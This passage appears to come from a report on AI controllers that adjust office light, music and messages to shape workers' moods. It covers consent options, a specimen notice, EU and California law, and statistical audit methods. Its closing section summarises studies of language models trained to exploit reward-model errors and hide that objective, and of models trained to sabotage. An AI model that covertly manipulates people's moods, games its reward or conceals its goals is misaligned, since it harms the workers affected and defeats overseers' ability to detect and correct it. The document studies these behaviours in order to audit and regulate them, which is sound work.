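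Nobody in the study had used a mood-aware room, and university groups may have more say over their surroundings than support workers do. In three of the groups, supervisors and PhD researchers answered together, which may have made some people less frank. Participants preferred group-level data, but this protects individuals only if the group is large enough. The study's groups had only three or four members, and in a team of three, a sudden drop in the average would make it easy to tell who was unhappy.

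### Alternatives to a signature

The simplest alternative is to let each person control the settings meant to affect their mood. A desk lamp with a manual switch, headphones and an option to receive every message at once would let a worker refuse an adjustment at two o'clock and accept it at four, without explaining either decision. This avoids the problem of imposing one setting on everyone in a shared room. But people override only what they notice, so manual controls offer little protection against a lamp that brightens very slowly. Managers shouldn't be able to see who uses the override.

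The company could create an opt-in zone for anything people have to share. If each of the 200 workers agrees with probability 0.9, about 20 will want ordinary conditions, and 30 ordinary desks would be enough about 99% of the time. The drawbacks are that sound travels, teams may have to sit apart, and anyone can see who has refused. The company could disguise refusals by seating some randomly chosen willing workers at the ordinary desks each week.

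Neither arrangement does much to correct the imbalance of power. A union or works council (an elected body that represents a company's staff) can refuse on everyone's behalf without exposing any individual. It can also hire an expert, negotiate limits and ask for a share of the gains. One participant in Chowdhary and colleagues' study wanted to be treated "like a shareholder" in return for sharing data. The GDPR allows member states to set specific rules for employees' data through collective agreements, and the Article 29 Working Party recommends involving a representative sample of employees in writing and evaluating monitoring policies. But a collective agreement doesn't mean that each member consents. Most people may welcome music that a noise-sensitive colleague can't bear, so the agreement should limit what the employer can do and leave individuals free to refuse what it permits.

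A collective agreement also protects workers only if their representatives have real bargaining power. UK law gives workers little scope to influence decisions about surveillance technology, according to *Negotiating the future of work surveillance*, from the British think tank IPPR. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation that ran from July to September, includes a possible duty on employers to consult and negotiate with unions or elected representatives before introducing workplace monitoring. Employers would have to seek agreement but could go ahead without it. The government also acknowledges that existing consultation duties tend to suit one-off events such as redundancies, while monitoring tools often arrive through pilots and updates. A learning controller is an extreme case, and regular reviews with staff representatives, which the document cites as good practice,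 would suit it better than one negotiation at the start. In December the UK was still considering what to do, according to Hodge (2026), in *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools*.

A public register could list every setting the controller can change, along with its limits, the data it uses and its purpose. Applicants could read it before accepting a job, which would make it more reasonable to treat the controller as a condition they had accepted. Spain has adopted a narrower form of disclosure. Royal Decree 723/2026 requires employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms and gives them 30 working days to answer requests from existing workers (Rijo, 2026, *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms*). A controller may revise its policy every week during that time, so a register would have to show the current version. Even then, it would not give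 anyone the power to refuse, and the company could list only the purposes it knows about.

Asking people to renew their consent while the system is off addresses its effect on their mood. The company would switch the controller off for two weeks, then have a person send the request and allow several days for an answer. The break removes the immediate effect of the settings but can't undo a year of getting used to them. Someone may renew because the two weeks felt dull, though that could be a good reason. Renewal also doesn't address fear of the employer, and people will click through the requests without reading them if they come too often.

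These measures work best together, because none of them meets all the conditions.

### A specimen notice

The notice below is for a version of the office controller that uses desk lamps and headphones instead of shared lights and speakers. The company has agreed on the limits with staff representatives, tested the wording on a panel of workers, and kept 30 desks away from the adjusted lamps.

> **Automatic light, music and message timing: your choice.** [Company name] would like to use an AI system that adjusts your desk lamp, the music in your headphones and the time when non-urgent messages reach you. Its goal is to increase the number of cases we close, not to improve your wellbeing. It may do this partly by changing how you feel, for example by making you more alert. The system uses the time of day, the length of the queue and how quickly you have been closing cases. It has no camera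 or microphone and does not try to identify your emotions, and we will not use its records to judge your work. It can make your lamp up to a quarter brighter than normal, play music from a list that your staff representatives have approved, and hold non-urgent messages for up to two hours, but never messages about pay, conduct, health or the security of your job. A small light on your desk shows when it is changing the lamp or the music, and every message shows when the sender wrote it. The system returns to ordinary settings whenever we announce changes to pay or conditions or ask for overtime. It learns, so its choices within these limits will change, and we do not yet know how they will affect you. Studies of similar changes have mostly found small effects on mood, and some people felt worse. You may also feel less tired than you are, so please take your breaks. Each month we will publish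 what we learn about cases closed, mood and tiredness, for groups of at least 20 people. Please choose yes or no separately for light, music and message timing. If you do not answer, we will take it as no. You can change any answer on this screen at any time, and ordinary settings will return within a minute. We will then stop using your data for that purpose and delete what we no longer need. You can also book a desk away from the adjusted lamps here without giving a reason. Your answers will not affect your pay, targets, shifts or prospects. Your manager cannot see them, and we will not compare your results with those of people who chose differently. A yes lasts six months, or until we change the system's goal, the information it uses or the limits above, if that is sooner. Before we ask again, we will switch the system off for two weeks. Your staff representatives will then send you the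 request, and you will have a week to decide. You can see the current settings in our public register. For questions or complaints, please contact [name], who works for your staff representatives and does not report to your manager.

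## What the law forbids and what it leaves open

Some laws forbid employers to use certain software even on staff who have agreed to it, so a signed notice would not make every version of the office controller lawful. Most of these laws concern reading people's feelings. The rules on changing feelings are looser and apply mainly when someone is likely to be seriously harmed.

### Europe's ban on inferring emotions

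The EU's 2024 AI Act has prohibited a short list of AI practices since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(f) prohibits the sale or use of AI systems for inferring a person's emotions in a workplace or educational institution, except for medical or safety reasons. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains in detail how the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets the ban. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

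Under the guidelines' broad interpretation, a workplace can be an office, a shop, a car or a virtual space. The ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees.

A call centre may not use webcams or voice analysis to track whether its staff are angry, but this article doesn't stop it from tracking whether customers are. If a product like CallFinder works from people's voices, the article would allow a call centre to use it to detect emotion in customers but not in staff. Staff may use emotion recognition for their own training, provided the results don't reach human resources and can't affect their jobs.

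Software may also record that someone is smiling, as long as it doesn't infer that the person is happy. The meeting sidebar that timed people's smiles and nods would probably be lawful on this reading.

The exception for medical and safety reasons is narrow. Under the guidelines, only certified medical devices qualify for treatment, and safety covers protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. An employer can't use the exception to monitor general stress, look for burnout or depression, or measure motivation or job satisfaction. It may measure stress or poor concentration where these create a specific danger, such as when someone operates hazardous machinery. Even then, the employer should check whether a less intrusive method would work, and it can't use the data to assess the person's performance.

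A support office has no danger of this kind. An emergency dispatch centre might, because a dispatcher's panic could cost a caller's life.

The ban therefore covers even cameras whose only purpose is to help stressed staff. Some workers may lose a useful service, but the loss is probably small so far, given how poorly face-reading software has matched what office workers say they feel.

### Text, groups and moods

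Article 5(1)(f) refers simply to AI systems that infer emotions. The European Commission limits it to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, because the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system has that limit. Faces, voices, posture, heartbeats and typing patterns all count, but the words someone types do not. On this reading, software may infer that a worker is furious from the wording of their chat messages, but not from their typing speed.

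This gap depends on a non-binding interpretation. The guidelines illustrate it with software that analyses the tone of an article, which is very different from analysing an employee's messages, and a court could apply the ban as literally written. If the gap remains, employers may be free to use text analysis, which was more accurate than face-reading software in Dragut and colleagues' robot conversations.

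Because the ban protects individuals, it also doesn't cover software that measures the general noise and mood of a crowd without inferring any particular person's feelings. A ceiling microphone that only measured how loud an office was might fall outside the ban. A team dashboard that averaged readings from individual faces would still be covered, because the software would have to infer each person's emotions before combining them. Under the guidelines, employers may not monitor the emotional tone of hybrid teams through voices and images from video calls, even to prevent conflict.

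The Act is less clear about whether a mood counts as an emotion. Its examples include anger, shame and amusement, which are usually brief feelings about something. The guidelines say that "emotion" has a wide meaning but don't mention moods when discussing the term. They do say that employers may not use biometric data to measure boredom, motivation or job satisfaction, any of which can last for weeks. A court would probably also forbid a camera that rated someone as "flat" all afternoon.

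Employers may be able to get around the ban by monitoring fatigue. The Act treats pain and fatigue as physical states, so software that detects them is not emotion recognition. The Japanese drowsiness controller would probably be lawful, although it was designed to speed up work, while the Act's example is preventing accidents among pilots and drivers. A tired face and a gloomy one can look much the same on a webcam, so a vendor could sell the same product as a fatigue detector or a mood detector. The guidelines warn companies not to avoid the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude", and regulators could object to the label "fatigue" on the same grounds.

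### The Budapest Bank case

Software that falls outside the AI Act's ban must still comply with the GDPR if it uses personal data. Hungary's data protection authority applied the GDPR to emotion recognition in February 2022, three years before the ban took effect. The European Data Protection Board's online summary, *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes the case. Budapest Bank recorded all its customer service calls. Every night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated how each customer had felt. It then ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied, and staff decided whom to call back.

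The bank didn't tell customers about this analysis or give them a way to object. It said a fuller announcement would make the start of each call too long, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's article *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022). The authority fined the bank about €650,000 and ordered it to stop analysing customers' emotions. The bank could continue the rest of the processing only if it complied with the GDPR.

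The law firm CMS reports in *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI* that the bank also used the results to rate its call handlers' work. Lewis Silkin adds that the bank had no system for protecting these employees. The authority told the bank to limit its use of their data to what was necessary and to inform them properly.

The decision didn't make emotion analysis unlawful in itself. CMS sees a hint in it that only informed and freely given consent could justify similar processing. Employers can rarely obtain such consent from staff, so this requirement would nearly rule out emotion analysis of employees.

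*What we can learn from the case*, by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the authority also criticised the software for predicting customers' emotions poorly. Inaccuracy can be a legal problem as well as a technical one, because people lose privacy without the company learning what it wanted to know. The authority thought AI should assess people's emotional state only in rare situations where the benefits outweigh the possible harm, such as treating certain patients.

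If the bank did the same today, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act would forbid it to infer employees' emotions from their voices. The article does not cover customers, who would still have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

### California's AB 1883

California's AB 1883 bans the reading of emotions at work, and the ban is not limited to biometric data. It is one of four laws on AI in the workplace that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Another, SB 947, stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people.

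The enacted text, available on CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), forbids employers to use an AI surveillance tool on employees to recognise, infer or predict an individual's emotional state, or to collect neural data (measurements of nervous system activity). A surveillance tool is any system or device that collects employees' data, activities, communications, biometrics or behaviour by means other than direct observation by a person.

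That definition includes communications, so using software to label workers' chat messages as angry or sad breaks the California law even if it is lawful in the EU. The act doesn't define "emotional state", but the phrase fits a mood more naturally than "emotion" does. The act also bans predictions, so an employer can't use such a tool to forecast who will be upset tomorrow.

In other ways the California law is narrower than the European ban. It refers to employees, so it seems to leave out independent contractors and job applicants. An April 2026 draft covered contractors, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *AB 1883* (2026). The draft would also have banned tools that infer whether workers take part in legally protected activity or that draw conclusions from how they walk. Local governments feared that a court could apply the bill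 to ordinary tools such as key fobs, Slack and security cameras. The final act covers only emotional states and neural data.

The safety clause also changed. The April draft let employers use surveillance tools for safety only if the tools didn't infer emotions. The enacted clause allows a tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if" it does neither of the two forbidden things, which could mean that a safety tool may infer emotions. If so, a California employer might be able to justify stress monitoring that the European exception would not allow.

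The penalty is up to $500 for each violation, but the act doesn't say how to count violations. Suppose the office controller used cameras to infer the emotions of its 200 workers. If each worker counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $100,000. If each reading counted, checking everyone every ten minutes would produce 9,600 violations in an eight-hour shift, with a maximum penalty of $4.8 million. For comparison, the AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices.

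The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. Senate amendments removed employees' right to sue, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. The final text still mentions an employee recovering a penalty, so there is some doubt about what workers can do on their own. If they cannot sue, they would have to persuade an official to take up the case.

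The enacted text doesn't give a start date. Under California's default rule for new laws, it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Europe's ban on harmful manipulation

AB 1883 restricts reading feelings, not changing them. An employer could fill a California office with music that puts people on edge without breaking this law, as long as no AI tool inferred how they felt. The AI Act goes further. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits manipulation by AI, but only if all four of these conditions hold:

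1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

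The office controller meets the first condition as soon as the company switches it on.

It could meet the second in several ways. A lamp that brightens too slowly for anyone to notice could be subliminal, since the guidelines include stimuli too subtle to perceive consciously. Music can be manipulative even though everyone hears it. The guidelines give the example of a system that uses background audio or images to alter people's mood, perhaps by making them anxious, and so influences their behaviour to the point of significant harm.

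The ban applies even if nobody intends the manipulation. The European Commission considers that it also covers systems that learn manipulative techniques during training and systems that pursue an implicit objective nobody programmed. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation, provided the system's supplier has taken suitable precautions against any reasonably likely significant harm. That exception would be hard to apply to the brisk music in the earlier example, because the controller kept choosing it mainly for its effect on workers' arousal.

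The third condition is harder to meet. Workers who have received no notice can't make an informed decision, because they don't know how the AI system may affect their behaviour. But the guidelines also require a substantial effect, and in the earlier example of workers made slightly less tired, each would take five unscheduled breaks in twenty afternoons instead of six.

A regulator would normally consider the average person in the affected group, and might well call one missed break a minor influence. A worker who stopped taking breaks altogether would have a stronger case. The regulator can also examine individuals if a system tailors its influence to them.

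For the fourth condition, the harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Regulators consider how severe it is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Tiredness after one shift would not be enough, but months of lost sleep might be, because the guidelines say that short-term effects can matter more when they are frequent, and they list insomnia among the physical consequences of psychological distress.

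However, under the guidelines, the effects on individuals must always be significant. A slight harm to each of 200 workers therefore probably doesn't qualify, even if the total is large. A related ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation, but it also requires significant harm.

The harm must also result from the behaviour that the technique distorted. The controller might play music that makes people miserable all day without changing when they take breaks or what they decide, roughly as the heavy metal did in the cooperation game. Article 5(1)(a) arguably wouldn't apply, because it protects people's decisions and not their moods as such.

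Suppose a controller learned to keep workers anxious because anxious people skip their breaks, and some workers became seriously ill from overwork. This could meet all four conditions, with the missed breaks as the distorted behaviour and the illness as the harm. An investigator would still have to show a plausible causal link from the music to the missed breaks and from the missed breaks to the illness, which could be difficult if the same workers had sick children or money troubles.

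Being open about the influence makes the ban less likely to apply. The European Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, in which people are aware of the influence and can choose freely. It would even allow language-learning software to use subliminal techniques on users who had given free and informed consent. A notice like the specimen would therefore strengthen the company's legal position, provided staff were really able to refuse.

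A company that never checks for harm is in a weaker position, because regulators consider what harm it could reasonably have foreseen and what it did to prevent that harm. Having no figures on exhaustion is not a sufficient defense.

### What changed in 2026

Systems that the AI Act doesn't prohibit may still have to meet its rules for high-risk AI, including those on risk management. The high-risk category includes emotion recognition systems that fall outside the ban and some systems for managing workers. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these systems. The technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

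The postponement didn't affect the bans on inferring emotions at work and on harmful manipulation, which have applied since February 2025. The Regulation also added two unrelated bans, on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material. Those took effect on 2 December 2026.

Systems on the market before December 2027 can remain outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, and so can further copies of the same model. If the office controller counted as high-risk, a vendor that sold one copy before that date could keep selling the same model for years without meeting the new requirements. It isn't clear whether a controller that rewrites its own policy every week has changed its design significantly.

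### Three versions of the office controller

Suppose the company runs the controller in an EU office and a California office, and can choose between three versions. All three adjust the same lights, music and messages to increase the number of cases closed. The first uses cameras to label workers' emotions, the second labels the emotions in their chat messages, and the third has only the time of day, the queue length and the number of cases each person closes. The table shows which bans would apply once AB 1883 is in effect.

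| Version | EU ban on inferring emotions | California's AB 1883 | EU ban on harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Applies | Applies | Only if all four conditions hold |
| Chat text | Probably doesn't apply | Applies | Only if all four conditions hold |
| Output data | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Only if all four conditions hold |

The camera version is unlawful in both offices because support work provides no medical or safety reason to use it. The text version is unlawful in California but probably falls outside the European ban. The ban would apply if an engineer added typing speed, which is biometric data, to improve the system's guesses.

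The two bans on reading emotions don't cover the output version, because it doesn't infer anyone's emotional state. It probably still counts as a surveillance tool under California's definition, because it collects data on employees' activities.

A company might also keep the cameras but drop the emotion labels, using software that learns directly which faces predict slow work and responds to them with brighter light. The company would argue that the software infers work pace, not emotion. Regulators could reply that software that treats anxious faces differently from calm ones is effectively inferring emotion. Neither law clearly settles this, and the answer may depend on whether investigators can show what the software has learned to distinguish.

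The last column is the same for every version because the ban on manipulation depends on what a system does to people, not on how it senses them. Cameras might still help a controller find susceptible workers, which would make serious harm more likely. They would also leave records of how those workers looked, while the only evidence from the output version would be a history of settings and closed cases.

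These laws therefore give an employer a good reason to remove the cameras and keep the music. Workers would gain privacy, but the controller could still raise output by changing how they feel. In the EU, the GDPR would require a legal basis for using their work records and an honest explanation of the purpose, and member states can adopt stronger protections for workers. To apply the ban on manipulation, though, a regulator would need to know how the settings affect people's moods, decisions and health, which the number of cases closed can't show.

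## How to audit for hidden mood steering

To show that a controller is secretly steering workers' moods to raise output, an auditor has to establish that the controller changes how workers feel, that its choices depend on how they feel, and that it makes those choices because they raise its reward. Each claim needs its own test, and each test can come out positive for an innocent reason.

| Claim | Test | Innocent explanation to rule out |
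|---|---|---|
| The controller changes mood | Switch it off at random and ask people how they feel | The change is an accidental side effect |
| Its choices depend on mood | Hide or alter the inputs that carry information about mood, and see whether the settings change | It responds to stress in order to relieve it, as the company announced |
| It does this because it pays | Estimate how much output comes through mood, then retrain the controller without credit for that part | The estimate is wrong |

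A controller can steer mood without using its inputs, for example by playing brisk music to the whole floor every afternoon. An auditor therefore shouldn't clear a controller just because it behaves the same when its inputs are hidden.

### Switching the system off at random

A holdout is a randomly chosen set of people, places or days for which the auditor switches the system off. For the office controller, "off" means fixed lighting, no added sound and messages that arrive when people send them. The auditor has to choose the days at random because the company would probably pick quiet ones, when people feel better anyway.

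*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest holdout test of mood so far. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users before the 2020 US election and paid 27% of them to stay off Facebook for six weeks and the rest to stay off for only the first week. Because everyone gave up Facebook for a while, the study felt similar to both groups, so people were less likely to report feeling better just because the researchers seemed to expect it. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations. The paper cites a meta-analysis in which the average psychological intervention improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations.

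A survey that asks only whether people feel good or bad can miss a change in loneliness. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 625 ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations but had no significant effect on general emotional state.

Some feelings also suit a short test better than others. *Psychometric Evaluation of Ecological Momentary Assessment Items for Mood* found that answers about feeling cheerful, relaxed or focused varied most from one moment to the next. Answers about feeling insecure, lonely or sad were steadier, and about half of their variation came from lasting differences between people. An auditor testing the effect of an afternoon's music should therefore ask how cheerful, relaxed or focused workers feel.

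The timing of questions about mood also matters. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed how many politically hostile posts 1,256 users of X saw over a week. When users answered questions inside the feed, those who saw fewer hostile posts were about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad on 100-point scales, and those who saw more were angrier and sadder by similar amounts. A survey after the study asked about the previous week and found no significant effect on emotions. An annual staff survey would be even less likely to detect how a controller affected people's moods on a given afternoon.

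Daily questionnaires should be short. NeCamp and colleagues asked hospital doctors a single question each evening because they expected longer questionnaires to get fewer replies. An auditor should also compare response rates on days with the controller on and off. If the controller makes people miserable and miserable people skip the question, the remaining answers will make mood look better than it is.

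### How small an effect the test can find

Suppose all 200 support workers report their mood every day for 40 working days, 20 with the controller on and 20 with it off. If each person's days are independent, there are 200 × 20 = 4,000 reports under each condition. The smallest difference the test can reliably find, in standard deviations of the daily reports, is

2.8 × √(2/4,000) ≈ 0.06

The 2.8 is the usual multiplier for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect with a 5% risk of a false alarm. By this calculation, the office could detect an effect about as large as that of leaving Facebook.

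The calculation assumes that the auditor can switch the controller on and off separately for each worker, which is possible with desk lamps and headphones. With ceiling lights and speakers, the whole floor has to change together. Everyone then shares whatever else happens that day, such as a computer failure or a rumour about redundancies. If the floor's shared mood varies from day to day by 0.3 standard deviations, the limit becomes

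2.8 × √(2 × (0.3²/20 + 1/4,000)) ≈ 0.27

The shared variation contributes 0.0045 to the sum in the inner brackets, and the variation between individual reports contributes only 0.00025, so hiring another thousand workers would hardly help. The auditor needs more days. If the whole floor is switched together, getting back to a detection limit of 0.06 would take about 760 working days, or roughly three years. A test with a limit of 0.27 would miss nearly everything a controller is likely to do, since most of the standardised effects in the trial of hospital doctors were between 0.05 and 0.15.

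*Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design* (Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) explains the problem using hospital wards that switch between two treatments. Results vary between wards, between periods within a ward, and between patients within a period. Because each ward gets both treatments, it can be compared with itself, which removes the lasting differences between wards but not the differences between periods. A 2015 review of such trials found that only 10% of sample-size calculations properly allowed for both the grouping and the switching.

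A better design divides the floor into zones. Suppose there are ten zones of 20 people, and each day a computer picks five to have the controller on. A computer failure now affects both halves of the comparison equally and cancels out. If each zone also has its own shared mood, varying by 0.1 standard deviations from day to day, the limit over 40 days is

2.8 × √(2 × (0.1²/5 + 1/100)/40) ≈ 0.07

This is nearly as good as switching each worker separately. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) likewise reports that switching several units in a balanced way gives a test more power. The main weakness in an office is that people in an "off" zone may hear their neighbours' music, which would make the two halves more alike and cause the test to underestimate the effect.

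### Effects that last beyond the day

Someone who went home exhausted on Monday, when the controller was on, may still be tired on Tuesday, when it is off. This makes Tuesday look worse than it should and the controller look better. Statisticians call this carryover, and it is the main difficulty with switchback experiments, which repeatedly turn something on and off for a whole system.

*Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) shows that when there is carryover, the error of a standard switchback shrinks with the cube root of its length rather than the square root. The auditor would then have to run the test eight times as long to halve the error, rather than four times. The paper also shows that discarding the data from just after each switch recovers most of the lost precision.

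Longer blocks also reduce carryover, but they leave fewer random assignments. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) warns that such tests can produce many observations from few independent assignments. Suppose the auditor switches the whole floor in two-week blocks for eight weeks, with two blocks on and two off, which allows only six possible schedules. If the real schedule shows the largest rise in tension of the six, that would still happen by chance one time in six, even with 8,000 mood reports. With one-week blocks, four on and four off, there are 70 possible schedules, so the same result would happen by chance only 1.4% of the time.

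How often to switch therefore depends on how long the effects last. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) recommends switching as often as possible when carryover is weak and neighbouring measurements tend to err in the same direction. Daily switching is probably reasonable for music and message timing. The auditor can check for carryover by comparing "off" days that follow an "on" day with those that follow another "off" day.

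Daily switching can't detect slow changes, such as workers getting used to hurried afternoons over a year. To find those, the auditor would have to keep some workers off the system for months. Comparing 40 of them with the other 160 would reliably detect only differences in average mood of about half a standard deviation or more. Pooling twenty similar offices would lower that threshold to about 0.11 standard deviations, which is a good reason for a union or regulator to coordinate audits across companies.

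### People the average leaves out

Because benefits and harms can cancel out, the auditor should name a few groups in advance to examine separately, such as new recruits, night-shift workers and people who started the week in a low mood.

Smaller groups are harder to protect. If the controller lowered the mood of four workers by a full standard deviation, the office average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations. Testing each person separately, with 20 days on and 20 off, can detect drops of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so it would probably catch most of the four. But 200 tests would produce about ten false alarms. The auditor would have to retest everyone flagged, which would remove most of the false alarms and keep most of the real cases.

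### Hiding what the controller can observe

To test whether the controller's choices depend on mood, the auditor runs a copy of the controller on recorded data and changes one input at a time. Suppose a version has a camera and receives an emotion label for each worker. The auditor takes 10,000 recorded moments, replaces each label with another worker's from the same hour, and finds that the copy chooses a different setting in 1,800 cases. Because the controller sometimes tries settings at random, the auditor also runs the copy twice on unchanged data and finds that 300 choices differ. The labels therefore account for roughly 1,500 changes, or 15% of decisions.

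Labels taken from real moments are better than invented ones. An invented combination, such as furious typing from someone who has been idle for an hour, may never have occurred in the office, and the controller's response to it may be meaningless.

Even without the label, the controller may make the same choices by relying on other signs of a slump. The auditor should identify which inputs, alone or together, predict the workers' own mood reports, and hide them all from the controller at once. In the basic office controller, the most likely such input is each worker's recent pace. Pace partly reflects mood and partly reflects how difficult the cases are, so a response to pace doesn't prove a response to mood. The evidence would be stronger if the controller treated two workers with the same queue and equally difficult cases differently after one reported a bad morning.

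Auditors can check messages more directly by comparing the times people pressed "send" with the times the controller delivered their messages. If criticism waits three hours on average and praise of the same length and urgency waits twenty minutes, the controller is sorting messages by something closely related to their emotional effect, regardless of how its inputs are labeled. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) made a similar comparison between the posts Twitter's ranking algorithm selected and a chronological feed. It found that the algorithm amplified emotionally charged posts that made users feel worse about their political opponents, and that users did not prefer the political posts it chose.

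The auditor can also test this in the live office by giving each worker, on some days, the settings the controller chose for a randomly selected colleague. The total amount of light and music stays the same, so any change in mood or output comes from matching settings to particular people. Workers would also find it hard to guess which days were shuffled, so their expectations should affect the results less than when the music simply stops.

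### Finding out whether mood pays

The first evidence of the controller's purpose is its reward. The auditor needs the code that calculates it and the rules the vendor uses to choose which version of the controller to copy from one office to the next, because those rules can favor behavior that the code doesn't reward. Logs show how the controller's behavior changed over time. For example, brisk music might rise from 10% of afternoons in March to 80% in June, just after the controller recorded more closed cases with the music on. That would show that the music increases the reward, but not that it does so because of how it makes people feel.

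Mediation analysis tries to separate the mood path from a setting's other effects on output, using two equations:

mood = a₀ + a × setting + error

cases = c₀ + c × setting + b × mood + error

A setting's effect on cases closed through mood is a × b, where a is how much the setting changes mood and b is how many more cases people close a day when mood is one unit higher. Adding c, the setting's effect by other routes, gives the total effect, a × b + c. For example, if brisk music raises arousal by half a standard deviation, and people close four more cases on days when arousal is one standard deviation higher, the effect through mood is 0.5 × 4 = 2 more cases a day.

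The holdout makes a trustworthy, because the auditor decides at random when the music plays. Nobody assigns moods at random, so b depends on stronger assumptions:

- Nothing else affects both mood and output. Rude customers break this assumption, since they upset people and also take longer to deal with.
- The setting doesn't change anything else that affects both. Fewer interruptions would make people calmer and also save them time.
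- Mood comes before the output it is supposed to explain. Closing a lot of cases can cheer people up too.
- The mood reports are reasonably accurate. If they are mostly noise, b will usually come out too small.
- A given change in mood has the same effect on output whether or not the music is playing. If it doesn't, the simple product a × b is wrong.

These errors can change the verdict. If half of the link between arousal and output is due to rude customers, the mood path adds one case instead of two. The music in the earlier example added three cases in total, so it would still add two without the mood path, the same as batching messages. The auditor should report a range of estimates and state how strong a hidden cause would have to be to reverse the verdict.

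Zhao and colleagues used mediation analysis to ask why giving up AI assistants reduced loneliness. They measured social life after one week and loneliness after two, so the supposed cause came first. More time spent socialising appeared to account for a reduction of 0.025 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.001 to 0.057). They call the analysis exploratory, which is sensible because the interval only just excludes zero and they did not randomly assign anyone to socialise more.

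An auditor could estimate b more accurately by cheering up randomly chosen workers in some unrelated way, perhaps with a small surprise gift. This works only if the gift affects output solely through mood, so coffee would be unsuitable because caffeine can affect output directly.

Retraining then tests whether the mood path explains the controller's behaviour. The vendor trains five new copies with the original reward and five with the estimated value of the mood path subtracted from it. Each group needs several copies because controllers with the same reward may learn different habits by chance. If the copies with the original reward play brisk music on about 80% of afternoons and the others on about 15%, the original controller was probably playing it because of its effect on people's mood.

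If all ten copies play the music equally often, it probably has some other use, such as covering chatter. Errors in the old logs or simulation used to train the copies, or in the estimated mood path, carry over to the result. Repeating the test with the lowest plausible estimate of that path helps, because a controller that stops playing the music even then must have depended heavily on the mood path.

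### When the controller is a language model

The basic office controller has three inputs and a few settings, so an auditor can try most combinations. That isn't possible with a language model that writes to workers or decides in words how to run the building. Researchers have practised auditing on language models that they had given a secret objective.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. They invented 52 such errors, including one that gave recipes higher scores for containing chocolate, and described them in fictional documents. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Those three had access to the model's internal workings and its training data. They searched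 the data, tested the model's behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into patterns people can interpret. The team that failed could only send the model messages and read its replies.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on the freely available Llama 3.3 70B. After training it to conceal its objective, they could no longer get it to reveal that objective by questioning it or by having it complete text in another role. Examining the model's internals was more promising, because one pattern became active whenever the model exploited a supposed error, whether by recommending a film or by urging someone to vote. No team unaware of the objective has tested whether this pattern would help them find it.

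In later work, AI agents do much of the auditing. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that holds hundreds of conversations with a model at once and found seven of ten planted behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with such an agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and raised no false alarms about two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

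Another approach is to train models to describe their own behaviour. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, planted known behaviours in hundreds of models and trained a small add-on that makes such models report what they have learned. When they applied it to the rebuilt model, it revealed 16 of the 52 planted errors, compared with two without the add-on. But the model's reports never included the objective behind the errors, which was to get high scores from reward models. An office assistant might similarly report that it praises people more in the afternoon, but not that it does so to close more cases.

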